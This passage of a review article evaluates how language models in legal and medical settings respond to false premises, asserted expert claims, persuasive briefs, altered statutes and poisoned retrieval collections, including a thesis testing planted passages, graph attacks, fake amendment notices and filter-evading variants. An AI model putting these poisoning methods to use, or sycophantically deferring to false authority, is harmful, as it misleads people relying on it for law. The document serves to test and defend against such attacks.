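The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, as do those in *Large Legal Fictions*, which is useful mainly as a baseline. The paper asked models about dissents that judges never wrote, and in what year the US Supreme Court had overruled cases that it never overruled. Across both kinds of question, PaLM 2 accepted the false premise 99% of the time, GPT-4 69%, GPT-3.5 52% and Llama 2 only 2%. Llama 2's rate was so low because the paper counted its denials that a real case or judge existed as rejections of the premise. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four on ordinary questions about cases, but it accepted more false premises than GPT-3.5.

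False premises still caused errors in later models. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted the assumptions in 18% to 25% of them. With so few questions, the margin of error is more than 10 points. Adding worked examples to the prompt increased acceptance in some cases, apparently because the models copied the pattern of answering but lacked the knowledge to object.

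In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2026) instead tested false claims that the user states openly. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects, three of them legal. Each model answered every question twice. The second version added a claim by a supposed expert in the field, such as an experienced physician for a medical question, that a particular wrong option was correct. The paper's follow rate, which is the same measure as the planted-answer rate, is the share of these second answers that matched the expert's wrong option.

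| Model | International law (120 questions) | Professional law (100) | All subjects (1,302) | Changed to the asserted answer, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.2% | 93.0% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Çelebi and colleagues single out international law as a fragile subject, with a follow rate of 94%. They present the rates for high-risk subjects as averages across all the models, but the 94% matches GPT-4's result. GPT-5's rate on the same questions was 5% (six answers out of 120), so the 94% is badly misleading as a description of current models.

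Law may still be somewhat harder than other subjects. GPT-5's answer matched the asserted one in 18 of 270 cases (6.7%) across the three legal sets, compared with 29 of 1,032 (2.8%) in the other subjects, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But in 35 of these 47 matches, GPT-5 had already given the same wrong answer without the expert's claim. It changed to the asserted answer in only 12. The higher rate in law may only mean that GPT-5 makes more of its own mistakes on legal questions. The last column of the table excludes matches that also occurred without the claim, so it better measures the claim's effect.

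Multiple choice probably makes resistance look easier than it is. On 100 open-ended science questions, the follow rate was 63% for GPT-4, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for GPT-5. Those questions were also harder, so the format cannot explain the whole difference. GPT-5's accuracy was 58% without the asserted answers and 61% with them.

Çelebi and colleagues also tested two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, a kind of comparison that is missing for legal training. The follow rate fell by 13 percentage points for the smaller model and by 27 for the larger, and clean accuracy rose for both. General assistant training therefore improved resistance in these two models, though the experiment does not show which part of the training was responsible.

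However, newer models are still vulnerable to some attacks on Chinese criminal cases. Chen and colleagues extended the work of Hu and colleagues to GPT-5.2, using attacks meant to leave the applicable law unchanged. GPT-5.2 lost 56% of its right answers, and its answer stayed exactly the same in only 6% of attacked cases. Neither figure is comparable with the PDRs above. GPT-5.2 had to list all the applicable articles instead of choosing one of four charges, so a single added or missing article counted as a change. Other figures in the paper suggest few of its lists were fully correct before the attacks. The attacks included prompt injections as well as misleading law and opinions, so the 56% does not measure the effect of false statements alone.

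### When an argument should change the answer

In all these tests, a model does best by ignoring what it is told. A court cannot do this, because parties have a right to argue their case and their arguments must be able to affect the outcome. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who has decided before hearing one side cannot give a fair hearing. But a judge should not always agree with the better advocate either.

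They studied this with 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument from each side to models acting as judges. They used 20 judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, and ran 24,000 trials. Each advocate argued either side at random. If only the merits mattered, each advocate should therefore win about half the time against any other, and the measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is the distance from that:

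persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

A value of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% (71% in the paper's rounding) of trials, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the averages were 60% to 63%, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of trials.

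The averages slightly exaggerate the effect. The formula doesn't account for which advocate did better, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge unaffected by advocacy would still show an average of around 54%, so the lowest reported figure, 58%, is closer to no effect than it looks. The results for the strongest and weakest advocates are less affected by this problem and give better evidence that advocacy mattered.

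Some of that influence may be proper, since an advocate might raise a point that the judge model would otherwise have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself, but showed one copy the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates of 51% to 68%, so the legal content of an argument had some effect. The influence of style is harder to measure. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models did. The judge models were apparently responding to something that the graduates did not value.

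The order of the arguments should not affect the verdict, but it often did. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11% to 18% of trials for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. That set-up also had the lowest average persuadability in the main experiment. Its verdicts were unstable and close to random, so neither advocate could gain an advantage; the low score did not reflect a consistent view of the law. Low persuadability is therefore a good sign only if the verdict also stays the same when the order changes.

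In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave the judge models only an argument against the verdict each had reached from the facts alone. The large models from the three companies changed their verdict in 7% to 19% of cases, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed it in 93%. When Suttle and Lillis presented the same argument as a reply in a conversation that included the model's original answer, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, rose from 11% to 55%, while the rate for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning fell from 17% to 11%. Someone who checks a legal conclusion with a chatbot and then disputes its answer may therefore get a different one, even if their argument is no better than what the chatbot would have seen in a brief.

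These results complicate the use of a clean answer as the baseline, which works well when a charge has one correct label. Suttle and Lillis reject that baseline for disputes between two parties, because a decision made before hearing the arguments is not the standard a court should meet. On a hard question, a verdict may properly change because of a relevant precedent, an overlooked exception or a flaw in the other side's reasoning. The change is a failure if it was caused by the order of the briefs, the fluency of the writing or the confidence of the speaker.

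By that standard, the reported opinions in the experiments by Hu and colleagues should have had no effect, because they gave no reasons and the facts already determined the charge. The judge's opinion is the least clear case, since much of the law in some countries consists of what judges have held. But a holding has weight because of which court made it, where that court ranks and what reasons it gave, and a bare report that "a judge" favours a charge of arson includes none of these. The model's task also matters, because a judge's known view is reasonable evidence for a tool that predicts how a court will rule, but not for one that has to decide the charge from the facts. *DLawBench* takes a similar approach to legal advice. It penalises reasoning that responds to the client but lacks independent legal judgment, and it needs the court record to determine whether a model has tested the client's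 account.

Suttle and Lillis did not test the effect of false law, because they told the advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts. A tester could adapt their design by writing two versions of one side's argument, identical except that one relies on an invented or inapplicable authority, and presenting each with and without a reply from the other side. If the version with the false authority wins more often, the model is open to knowledge injection. If the advantage disappears when the opponent points out the error, the model can use a correction but needs someone to supply it, which is little help to a person without a lawyer whose opponent has one.

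Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, raises the same concern about access to justice, since a model that favours the better advocate gives an advantage to parties who can afford one. He adds that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Anyone considering a model for decisions between two parties can use the order test without this comparison, by running every case in both orders and counting the verdicts that change.

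## Testing altered laws supplied as reference text

Molfetta and colleagues altered the text of the law itself, which the experiments with inserted opinions and provisions left intact. Their test set, LEGAL-LINK-EU, contains 1,127 four-option questions about how one EU act affects another. Each model answers under three conditions: from memory, with the true texts of both acts, and with altered copies of them. The altered copies simulate a legal product that retrieves the right documents in corrupted form.

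### Memory, true texts and altered texts

The questions come from 880 pairs of acts, dating from 1953 to 2025, that are recorded as related on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law portal. For example, one act may repeal, correct or extend the other. The supplied text averages about 2,300 words per question. The researchers gave the models the right pair directly, so search errors could not affect the results.

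Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, wrote both the questions and the altered texts. For each alteration, it received the question and the correct answer, and its task was to make a wrong option look right through indirect changes, such as changes to dates or scope.

One question asks which rules govern catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation has come into force. The new regulation takes over only saithe, while herring stays under an older one. In the altered version, the title and some added clauses suggest a single regime for all fishing voyages, and the herring provisions have been moved. A model that accepts this text as accurate will choose the option that applies the new regulation to both fish.

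| Model | From memory | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The true texts raised every model's accuracy by 21 to 36 percentage points. With the altered texts, every model scored lower than it had from memory. Six of the seven fell below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the altered texts steered them towards wrong options rather than just confusing them.

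The paper reports totals and does not track individual questions, but the totals show the minimum share of answers that changed from right to wrong. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 13.4% with the altered texts, so at least 49% of its answers changed from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1 8B, the minimum is 15%. Relative to accuracy with the true texts, the PDR is 86% for GPT-OSS 120B and 53% for Llama.

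The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Results by legal relation and amount of altered text

Each of the seven legal relations has 161 questions. The percentages below are averages of the seven models' scores.

| Relation | What the question turns on | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Whether a later act ends an earlier one wholly or in part | 82% | 14% |
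| Implicit repeal | Whether a later act displaces an earlier one without saying so | 85% | 13% |
| Obsolescence | Whether an act has formally dropped out of the law in force | 88% | 23% |
| Correction | Which wording counts after an official correction | 84% | 18% |
| Completion | How a supplementary rule combines with an existing condition | 86% | 13% |
| Extended validity | Whether an act is still in force on a boundary date | 91% | 12% |
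| Extended application | Whether a newly extended scheme still applies | 85% | 37% |

Molfetta and colleagues argue that models do poorly on implicit repeal even when the texts are true, and cite Llama's score of 62.1%. But Llama also scored 62.1% on explicit repeal, which had the lowest average score of the seven relations. The results therefore don't show that unstated relations are harder for models than stated ones.

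When given altered texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44% of the questions on extended application correctly, but no more than 13% of those on any other relation. The amount of rewriting doesn't explain the difference. Word order changed least in the texts on corrections, yet models answered only 18% of those questions correctly. A single model's score on 161 questions has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 8 points, so most of the smaller gaps mean little. But the gap for extended application is large enough that a test made up mostly of those questions would make a model look more robust than a test about repeals.

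For GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers also varied how much of the text they altered, dividing it into chunks and altering between 20% and 100% of them. Accuracy was 88.4% with the true texts, 35.7% with 20% of the chunks altered, and 14.8% with all of them altered. The last figure differs slightly from the 13.7% in the main results because these figures average three runs.

Most of the loss thus came from altering the first fifth of the chunks, after which the model kept only about 40% of its right answers. If the altered chunks fell at random, it should have kept about 80% if each answer depended on one chunk, or about half if each depended on three. One misleading passage can apparently outweigh several true ones, perhaps because the altering model wrote each passage with the question in mind.

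### The three indices

Molfetta and colleagues summarise these results with three indices. Let M be accuracy from memory, T be accuracy with the true texts, and A be accuracy with the altered texts, all as fractions. Each index simplifies to one error rate divided by another.

| Index | Original formula | Simplified | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding inefficiency | 1 − (T − M) ÷ (1 − M) | (1 − T) ÷ (1 − M) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
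| Parametric override | 1 − (M − A) ÷ (1 − A) | (1 − M) ÷ (1 − A) | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Citation sycophancy | 1 − (T − A) ÷ (1 − A) | (1 − T) ÷ (1 − A) | 0.087 | 0.47 |

The grounding inefficiency index compares errors made with the true texts to errors made from memory, so a low value means that the true texts helped. The parametric override index compares errors made from memory to errors made with the altered texts. A low value is meant to show that the altered text displaced parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in the model's weights. The citation sycophancy index compares errors made with the true texts to errors made with the altered ones. A low value is meant to indicate high sycophancy, meaning that the model defers too readily to the text.

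GPT-OSS 120B was wrong on 37.4% of questions from memory, 7.5% with the true texts and 86.6% with the altered texts. Its grounding inefficiency is 7.5 ÷ 37.4, or 0.20, and its parametric override is 37.4 ÷ 86.6, or 0.43. Multiplying them cancels the 37.4 and leaves 7.5 ÷ 86.6, or 0.087, which is the citation sycophancy index. For every model, this third index is the product of the other two, so it is not separate evidence.

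The citation sycophancy index is also a poor measure of robustness, because it falls whenever a model gets better at using true texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B did almost equally well with altered texts, answering 14.0% and 13.4% of questions correctly. But Gemini made only 2.5% errors with the true texts, so its index is 0.029, a third of GPT-OSS 120B's, which makes it look three times as sycophantic.

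Extreme cases show the problem with the index more clearly. A model that answers every question correctly with the true texts and 95% correctly with the altered ones gets an index of 0, the worst possible score, although its PDR is only 5%. A model that ignores the texts and guesses scores 25% in both conditions and gets an index of 1, which supposedly indicates complete resistance. For the seven real models, the ranking by resistance on the index is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy with the true texts. The three accuracies are a better basis for comparing products.

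### Whether larger models are easier to mislead

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. They base this partly on the indices, which give larger models lower scores because they read true texts better. They also compare GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 13.4% with altered texts, to the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, which scored 20.3%. The two models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

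With altered texts, accuracy was 17.7% for Qwen-3 4B and 20.3% for Qwen-3 8B. It was 13.7% for GPT-OSS 20B and 13.4% for GPT-OSS 120B. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither family shows a clear effect of model size.

With altered texts, GPT-OSS and Gemini scored 13% to 14%, while the Qwen and Mistral models scored 18% to 20%. That gap is probably real but modest, and differences in training could explain it just as well as model size. Llama's score of 31.8% makes the trend look much steeper, but Llama also gained least from the true texts, and its score with altered texts is not far above guessing. It may have been harder to mislead partly because it made poor use of any text.

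The paper suggests that when models are trained to reason at length, their reasoning leads them to accept false context. Its experiment can't test this well, because the researchers ran the GPT-OSS models at low reasoning effort and limited Gemini to a comparable 1,024 tokens of reasoning. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, did vary reasoning effort. It added one false statement supporting a wrong option to each question and measured the share of right answers lost. More reasoning reduced this share from 40% to 36% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 62% to 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 38% to 54% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

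Findings outside law also conflict on how model size affects susceptibility. According to *MillStone* (2025), Su and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family when a text contradicted what they had learned. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found the opposite for plain false statements. They put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong capital of Germany, before a question on the same fact and measured how much it raised the model's internal score for the wrong answer. As the Cerebras-GPT models increased in size from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the effect fell from 9.7 to 2.3. When the inserted text was only a random word, the effect grew from 0.8 to 2.0. Pythia, another older model family, showed the same pattern.

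*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested how models respond to false rules taught through several worked examples. The prompts hinted that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, and asked for the real answer. Among responses that followed either the real rule or the false one, the share following the real rule fell from 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B to 24.1% for Qwen3-14B. Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. The share following the real rule varied widely among newer and much stronger models, from 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

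The type of false text may explain much of this disagreement. A larger model is more likely to have learned the capital of Germany, which can help it reject a false sentence about it. It is also better at extracting a rule from a page and applying it, which makes it more likely to apply a false rule. An altered regulation is closer to the second case, since a model has to interpret the text correctly to give the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to produce.

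More capable models aren't reliably better at judging which law applies either. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with no attack, on Chinese civil cases from around the introduction of the Civil Code in 2021. The models had to name the applicable provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the earlier law did. Across all the reasoning settings tested without hints, the best score on the earlier-law cases was 29%, from the fairly small Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored 1%. A tester who alters dates therefore needs the model's score on unaltered cases of each type, because the model may already tend to apply the newer law.

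Capability does seem to help in some settings. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used questions from *MedMisBench* and found that fabricated evidence led a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to the planted answer in 63% of cases, GPT-OSS 120B in 43% and GPT-5.4 in 21%. The three models differ in much more than size, though, so this comparison isolates the effect of size no better than the legal one does. Together, these results support no general rule about size, and results often differ more between developers than within a model family. Because size is not a reliable guide, a firm choosing between two versions of a model should run the attack on both.

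### Whether law is more fragile than medicine

For comparison, Molfetta and colleagues ran the same three conditions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using passages a language model had written as the unaltered reference text. They conclude that models are more easily misled about law than about medicine, and attribute this to the difference between legal authority and biological fact.

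| Model | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts | PDR, law | PDR, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 17.7% | 11.0% | 78% | 84% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 20.3% | 18.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 31.8% | 11.9% | 53% | 81% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 19.5% | 13.0% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.7% | 51.5% | 85% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4% | 54.8% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 18.8% | 86% | 79% |

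With altered texts, four of the seven models have a lower medical score than legal score. Swapping the two columns would reverse that finding, but the published breakdown by legal relation confirms their order. Its altered-text scores average 13.4% for GPT-OSS 120B and 31.8% for Llama, the same as in the legal column.

Only the two GPT-OSS models were much more robust in medicine than in law. Without them, the average score with altered texts was 21% in law and 15% in medicine. As further evidence of the contrast, the paper reports that accuracy fell more steeply in law as the researchers altered more of the text. From 20% to 100% altered, it dropped by 21 points in law and 15 in medicine. But that experiment used GPT-OSS 20B, which the paper presents as a representative mid-sized model, although it is one of the two models that were much more robust in medicine.

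The parametric override index, by contrast, is lower in medicine than in law for all seven models. By the paper's definition, this means that altered texts displaced more stored knowledge in medicine. For GPT-OSS 120B, the index is 0.35 in medicine and 0.43 in law, although the model kept 54.8% accuracy in medicine and 13.4% in law. The index is lower in medicine partly because the model made fewer errors from memory there, so it cannot settle the comparison between the two fields either.

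The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to biology or authority. True reference texts improved medical scores by at most 3 points, because the exam questions describe the patient fully and test general knowledge. The legal questions concern the contents of particular documents. The legal prompt included instructions to study how one act affects the other and pay close attention to its articles, followed by a warning about misleading details. The medical prompt had no such instructions and a stronger warning that the passages might be incomplete, partly incorrect or irrelevant. The altered legal texts also kept more of the original words than the medical ones but rearranged them more.

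Accuracy on medical questions can also fall sharply. In *MedMisBench*, one false statement reduced average accuracy across 11 model set-ups from 71% to 38%. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), five models had accuracies between 14% and 48% on MedQA when given misleading passages in the style of RAG results.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the effect of a falsehood depended heavily on its apparent source and its type. Models lost 70% of their right answers when the false statement appeared to come from a guideline or similar authority, 65% when it had no stated source, and 19% when it was a patient's own claim. Invented exceptions and altered thresholds did more harm than irrelevant but striking details. If law does turn out to be more vulnerable, the reason may be that statutes consist largely of rules, exceptions and thresholds issued by an authority.

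### When following the supplied text is an error

The researchers designed the legal questions so that nobody could resolve them without the source documents, and then replaced those documents with altered ones. Calling a model sycophantic for following the altered text implies that it should have known not to, but it may have been doing the task correctly with the only text it had.

Models answered 44% to 71% of the questions correctly without the documents, so the questions depended on the documents less than intended. Some of these correct answers may have come from clues in the answer options, which helped models on other legal exam questions. Others presumably came from knowledge of EU law, in which case the models did give up right answers they could have kept.

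Molfetta and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that the prompt warned about misleading details, which allowed models to discount the texts. That is a fair answer when the altered text contains evidence of the change. In the fishing example, the altered version still has provisions on herring elsewhere, so a careful reader could notice that they conflict with the new blanket clause. In another example, the threshold at which the Commission must inform the Council changes from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU, the EU's former currency unit. A reader who doesn't remember the original figure has little reason to doubt the new one. The model that altered the texts also had instructions to leave no obvious sign of manipulation.

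The same warning accompanied the true texts, and a model that took it too seriously would have lost accuracy there. The scores show how large that cost would be. If GPT-OSS 120B ignored all supplied texts, it would score 62.6%. If it always relied on them and a share p of them were altered as thoroughly as in this test, it would score

92.5% − p × (92.5% − 13.4%)

The two are equal when p is about 0.38, so this model does better by relying on the text unless more than 38% of the texts it receives are altered. The threshold is 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59% for Llama. Real collections presumably contain far fewer altered texts, so training a model to distrust its sources in general would do more harm than good. But good average performance doesn't protect a particular client, because an attacker will choose to alter the document that decides the case.

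Researchers also disagree about what to count as a success. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on conflicts between context and memory usually treats following the context as correct, so the same behaviour can score high on one benchmark and low on another. Their own test partly avoids this problem by including hints that the false rule doesn't apply. Comparing two published robustness figures requires knowing which answer each benchmark treats as correct.

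Expert review of the altered texts would show how many of the legal questions still have their original answer. Zhou and colleagues had clinicians, clinical students and researchers review a sample of 89 medical items, and the original answer was still correct in 84% of them despite the false statement. Reviewers of LEGAL-LINK-EU could separate the questions whose altered text contains a detectable conflict from those whose text simply states different law. Failures on questions with a detectable conflict would be evidence of poor legal reading, while failures on the others would show only that a model gives wrong answers when its source is corrupted and it has no way to check it, which is a reason to protect the source.

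The medical results also suggest how much a second source could help. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true statement for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added statements, although models still lost 19% of their right answers. In a separate test on very hard questions, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool cut the share of right answers lost to a single false statement from 82% to 16%. LEGAL-LINK-EU provides neither true statements to counter the false ones nor web search, so its scores apply to systems with one corrupted source, not to those whose search also returns true documents.

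## Testing and filtering a legal database that contains false law

Molfetta and colleagues gave their altered texts directly to the models. In a product that searches a document collection, false law can do harm only if the search returns it and the model then relies on it, usually over true passages from the same search. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues designed an influential early attack around these two steps. Each false passage joins text that the search is likely to match, such as the question itself, to text that supports a wrong answer. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues note in *TRIS* (2026) that five such passages per question gave a success rate above 90% on general-knowledge questions. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), later attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the system.

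A test of the search reveals little about the model's answers, and vice versa. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested only the search. For each question they planted five documents that contained only the question, and a neural search model ranked at least one of them in its top ten every time. These documents contained no claims for a model to repeat, but they pushed useful documents down the ranking. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, traced planted documents from the search to the answer. In one of their tests, the evidence for 65% of questions included a planted document, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 27%.

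### False building regulations in a RAG system

The closest thing to a test of a poisoned legal database is a November 2026 master's thesis by He. Its collection consists of the UK government's Approved Documents, which give official guidance on meeting the building regulations, and an accompanying manual. It contains no case law, and most correct answers are numbers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

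The system was LightRAG, an open-source program that searches both a graph and the text, which was split into 850 passages. A language model builds the graph by reading every document and recording the things mentioned in it, the relations between them and a short description of each. The answering model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, receives material from both sources.

He wrote 150 questions, 93 of them about provisions that protect life, and chose a false value for each. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the false value, omitted the right one and was not a refusal. All four attacks worked by adding documents to the collection:

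- The text attack used passages that repeated the question and stated the false value in the style of a provision.
- The graph attack made false claims about when a provision applies. It tied them to something that several parts of the guidance mention, such as hot water, so that they would enter the graph.
- The amendment attack used invented notices that a 2026 amendment had changed a value.
- The adaptive attack had three versions, each written to get past one layer of the defence.

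The text attack shows the gap between retrieval and belief. These are its results with no defence, averaged over three runs of each question:

| Planted passages per question | False value replaced the right one | Right value missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% |

Every answer already cited the planted passage when there was only one, so extra passages could not improve retrieval. They did raise the planted share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42%. The right value also disappeared far more often than the false one replaced it.

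Before running any attack, He registered ten predictions.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| With five passages, the text attack succeeds on more than 10% of questions | Held: 33 of 150 |
| Success rises with the number of passages | Held |
| The graph attack succeeds more often than the text attack | Not supported: 22 of 150 against 33 |
| The text attack lowers accuracy on other questions | Inconclusive: 4 points lower, within chance |
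| The full defence at least halves attack success and keeps it to 10% or less | Held against the graph attack, with 80% of attacked questions refused; not run against the text attack |
| The defence costs less than 5 points of accuracy when there is no attack | Tested for the retrieval filter only: held in one version, failed in another |
| Weighting errors by danger changes the error rate | Slight rise, within uncertainty |
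| Laxer and stricter false values succeed at different rates | No difference: 18% each |
| An adaptive attacker does better against the full defence | Not supported |
| The model sounds less certain when it is wrong | Not supported |

The weaker result for the graph attack does not show that a graph protects a system. The two attacks differed in both their targets and the claims in their passages, and the difference between their results is not significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. The text attack also worked with the graph switched off.

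### What the defences cost

The first defensive layer, a retrieval filter, ranks each passage before the model sees it:

rank = a × similarity to the question + b × trust − c × oddity

The weights a, b and c are fixed. Trust is 2 if the passage comes from a document that is on an approved list and has the same digital fingerprint as the official file, and −1 if the system cannot trace the passage to the list. Oddity is high for passages that are near-copies of others or that only one search route finds. The second layer compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 official values and deletes relations that contradict it. In the third layer, a citation check, a small language model tests whether the cited sources support each sentence of the answer. If they do not, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

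He ran every combination against the graph attack, with 72 attacked questions and 78 others. Refusals count as wrong answers here.

| Defence | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Right answers, attacked questions | Right answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Retrieval filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
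| Filter and graph check | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Filter and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph and citation checks | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The full defence has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is close to useless because answers to ordinary questions would be right less than a quarter of the time. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the 0% rate.

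In this run, the citation check withheld answers because it could not confirm them. It never found a source that contradicted an answer. Confirmation failed partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A better-built check might refuse less, but it would still measure whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Without the retrieval filter, the checker's average confidence was higher for wrong answers that cited planted text (0.74) than for right answers (0.64), because the planted text supported the wrong answers.

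The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered about half the questions, and the check could not catch false claims about when a rule applies, because they contain no wrong number.

The retrieval filter provided nearly all the protection, without judging whether any passage was true. It excluded the planted passages because their documents were not on its list of permitted documents. It failed in 5 of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted passage. When He captured the model's full input for two of these questions, the false claims appeared in the graph's descriptions. LightRAG merges these descriptions from several documents without recording which document each statement came from, so the filter could not remove the false claims. To keep them out, an operator would have to check documents before the system indexes them.

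The filter's effect also depends on its settings. One version caused no measurable loss of accuracy on an unpoisoned collection, but another, which compared passages with a different search route through the graph, lowered accuracy by 32 points. The filter also helped less when the citation check was running, raising accuracy on attacked questions by 15 points, compared with 44 when it worked alone. A buyer therefore needs test results for the exact combination of settings and defenses in the product.

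### Adaptive attacks and confident errors

None of the adaptive versions did better than the ordinary graph attack, even with no defence running. The version designed to look relevant and unremarkable to the filter succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary attack. The version aimed at the citation check, which placed a supporting sentence beside the false claim, succeeded 9% of the time. The third version moved the false value to a topic that the official table did not cover. This was possible for only 32 of the 72 questions, and the attack almost never worked.

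Against the full defence, all three were no more successful than the ordinary attack, because the filter excluded every planted passage for not being on the approved list. He later ran them with only the citation check active and again found no clear gain. These results are weak evidence of security, because the attacker was meant to revise its text using the checker's verdicts but never received them. The experiment also didn't test the obvious attack on this kind of filter, which is to get a document onto the approved list.

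The model's tone gave users little warning that an answer might be wrong. When the collection was poisoned and had no defence, accuracy fell from 90% to 68%, but the share of answers that stated a requirement firmly, with words such as "must" and no hedging, fell only from 63% to 59%. Comparing right and wrong answers directly is less informative because the comparison includes only 16 wrong ones.

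Asking the model to rate its own confidence did not solve the problem. It never gave a rating below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 75 questions that the text attack targeted, it gave 134 answers the top rating, and only 12% of those were correct. Wrong answers to these questions tended to have higher ratings than right ones, possibly because a model that notices a conflict between its sources becomes less confident even when it chooses correctly.

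### When the amendment is genuine

The invented amendment notices were the most effective attack, though the study by He tried only three. One raised the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 to 900 millimetres. All 18 answers across the three cases repeated the false value and said a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. The attack success rate was nevertheless zero because the answers still mentioned the old value, and the automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 as fully correct. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a similar earlier attack that presents the right answer to a general-knowledge question as outdated.

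Such notices are hard to filter because genuine amendments also contradict the older texts in a collection. Suppose a housing act gives tenants 28 days to challenge a rent increase, and an amendment cuts this to 14 days from 1 March. A tenant who receives a notice in April asks how long they have. The search returns the amendment and four older texts: the act as first published, two guides and a textbook. The right answer is 14 days, but four of the five texts give 28, and a tenant who relies on the majority could miss the deadline.

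Now suppose that no such amendment exists and an attacker planted the notice. The five passages could be identical, but the right answer would be 28 days.

| Rule for choosing | Amendment genuine (answer: 14 days) | Amendment fake (answer: 28 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 28, wrong | 28, right |
| Follow the newest text | 14, right | 14, wrong |
| Follow the newest text confirmed by an official register | 14, right | 28, right |

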